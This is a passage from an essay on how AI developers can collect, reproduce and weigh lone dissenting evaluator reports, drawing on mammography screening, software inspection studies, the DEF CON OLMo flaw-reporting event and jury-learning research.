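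Who reviews a lone report also matters. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) describes a Dutch programme that added readings by radiographers, who take the images, to those of radiologists, who normally interpret them. The radiographers flagged 713 mammograms that the radiologists had not referred for further tests. The radiologists looked again and referred 122 of these women, 36 of whom had cancer. But they dismissed 28 other flagged abnormalities that later proved to be cancer.

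The reviewers accepted only 36 of the 64 cancers that another kind of reader had noticed. Comfortable evaluators could similarly dismiss a real problem if they only decide whether an uneasy colleague's report sounds reasonable. A reviewer should therefore test what the report predicts before judging it.

### Collecting and reproducing reports

Evaluators should write their reports before discussing them. Johnson and Tjahjono (1998), in *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?*, compared software reviews by groups of three, with and without meetings. Across 24 groups, reviews with meetings took significantly more effort and did not find significantly more defects, but they did produce fewer false positives. This suggests that evaluators should look for problems separately, then discuss which ones are real. If the reports are already written by then, the discussion also can't stop a lone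 evaluator from recording a problem.

Next, someone who doesn't know who made the report should try to reproduce it. Otherwise, the checker may give up early on a report from a colleague known for complaining. The checker should run each prompt many times. If a prompt produces a bad reply 5% of the time, ten runs have only a 40% chance of producing one, while 59 runs have a 95% chance. Failing to reproduce the problem in a few runs is therefore poor evidence that the evaluator was wrong.

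The checker should judge whether the behaviour occurs separately from whether it is a fault. A comfortable checker can confirm that a chatbot praises bad essays as highly as good ones, even if they think this is harmless. The developer can then ask a representative panel whether it is acceptable. If the checker has to make both judgments at once, one who doesn't mind flattery may not report it.

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a large attempt to check reports about an AI model. At the DEF CON hacker convention in 2024, 495 people looked for ways that OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, fell short of its documentation. Over two days they submitted 200 reports, and each had to show that the problem was important, well supported by evidence and contrary to the documentation.

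The organisers recorded every prompt and reply, so participants could not hide attempts in which the model behaved well. Spot checks showed that some participants made claims their own data did not support. Reviewers gave a report a full review only if it passed quick initial checks. They returned most reports at this stage, usually because the participant had shown one example of a known type of failure rather than a systematic flaw.

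This distinction helps with lone reports, but a developer shouldn't apply it too strictly. A single flattering reply may be an accident, and it takes repeated tests to show a pattern, but a reply that gives a dangerous drug dose deserves attention even if the checker never sees another.

A reporter also needs some protection from a developer who rejects reports too quickly. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes letting the reporter appeal to a separate panel of adjudicators. If the developer argues that the reporter selected unrepresentative examples, the panel can ask the developer for supporting data. The right to appeal matters most for skeptics inside a company, whose managers may have both the model's data and a launch date to meet.

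### Keeping a minority judgement

When evaluators accept the same facts and still disagree, a developer can report how many held each view instead of a majority verdict, for example that two of six found a reply manipulative. Simulations by Pandita and colleagues suggest that the full distribution of judgements contains useful information. On the DICES safety conversations, measures that used it detected a worsened model with 1,000 ratings, while accuracy based on the most common label needed 5,000. But the 1,000-rating tests had 100 people rate each conversation. One objection from six evaluators is consistent with anything from under 1% to 64% of similar people objecting.

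A distribution also doesn't show who objected or why. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) address the first problem with software that predicts how each rater in a set would judge a new comment. A developer specifies the makeup of a "jury", such as half women, and the software predicts its verdict. When 18 moderators of online communities chose juries to judge whether comments were toxic, their choices changed 14% of the classifications.

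That result shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new classifications were better. To give skeptics a fixed number of seats, a developer would also need data on raters' attitudes to AI. Even then, the software could only extrapolate from judgements skeptics had already made, so it probably wouldn't detect a new kind of manipulation before a skeptic did.

An evaluator who disagrees with a verdict could write a one-page dissent giving examples, the predicted harm and what evidence would change their mind, and the people who decide on the release would have to read it. The evidence that this would help is indirect. Gordon and colleagues cite an experiment in which people reviewed more of the contentious cases themselves when they saw arguments for competing answers instead of raw distributions. Those arguments supposedly came from an AI, and managers under pressure to launch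 a product may pay less attention than the participants did.

The strongest protection is authority to delay a release. OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers shows why a developer might give evaluators this authority, but an unlimited veto would create the same problem as acting on every report. If each of six evaluators independently delayed one sound release in ten, 47% of sound releases would be late. A developer could instead let any evaluator who reports a serious fault delay the release for a few days while someone tries to reproduce it. This resembles the Norwegian rule, under which one radiologist can require a discussion but not decide its outcome.

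### What a mixed panel costs

Checking reports can take longer than finding the faults. If each of the 473 flagged answers in the earlier example takes five minutes to check, the developer needs about 40 hours to confirm 14 faults. Quick first checks can reduce this time, but they risk missing some of the 14. Schemes that take reports from outsiders have the same problem. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of why companies reject reports of security bugs, cites complaints from the founder of curl, a program for transferring data, about a flood of AI-generated reports.

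Rewards can add to reviewers' workload. McGregor and colleagues introduced $50 payments for interesting single examples, alongside $500 payments for systematic flaws, to keep participants motivated. So many people then submitted tricks for getting around the model's safeguards that the reviewers stopped paying $50 for them after the first day. Paying skeptics per report would probably have a similar effect, while paying them by the hour would not give them a reason to submit weak reports.

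Rejecting reports can also discourage evaluators. One security engineer at the event was frustrated when reviewers turned down his single examples and again when they changed the rules. After several discussions with them, he produced stronger evidence and eventually earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early payments. An evaluator who never learns why colleagues rejected a report may stop reporting or begin to suspect that the company is hiding something.

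The work can also distress evaluators, as it did in Kim and colleagues' exercise on prejudice, and people recruited for their sensitivity may find it hardest. An uneasy evaluator on a mostly comfortable panel may have to keep defending the same concern alone. The developer can limit exposure to upsetting material, let people stop without losing pay, and have someone else reproduce the worst examples. Adding a second uneasy evaluator may also help, though the two should still file their first reports separately.

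Finally, a lone skeptic can become a token whom managers point to as proof that they listened to criticism. Comfortable colleagues may also leave the doubting to the skeptic and check less themselves. In the example with five comfortable evaluators and one uneasy one, detection of functional faults would fall from 84% to 70% if each comfortable member's chance of catching one dropped from 0.30 to about 0.21. That loss would cancel most of the gain in detecting social faults. A developer can guard against these problems by giving everyone the same duty to report problems, and by counting how many of the skeptic's confirmed reports led to a change in the model or its release date.
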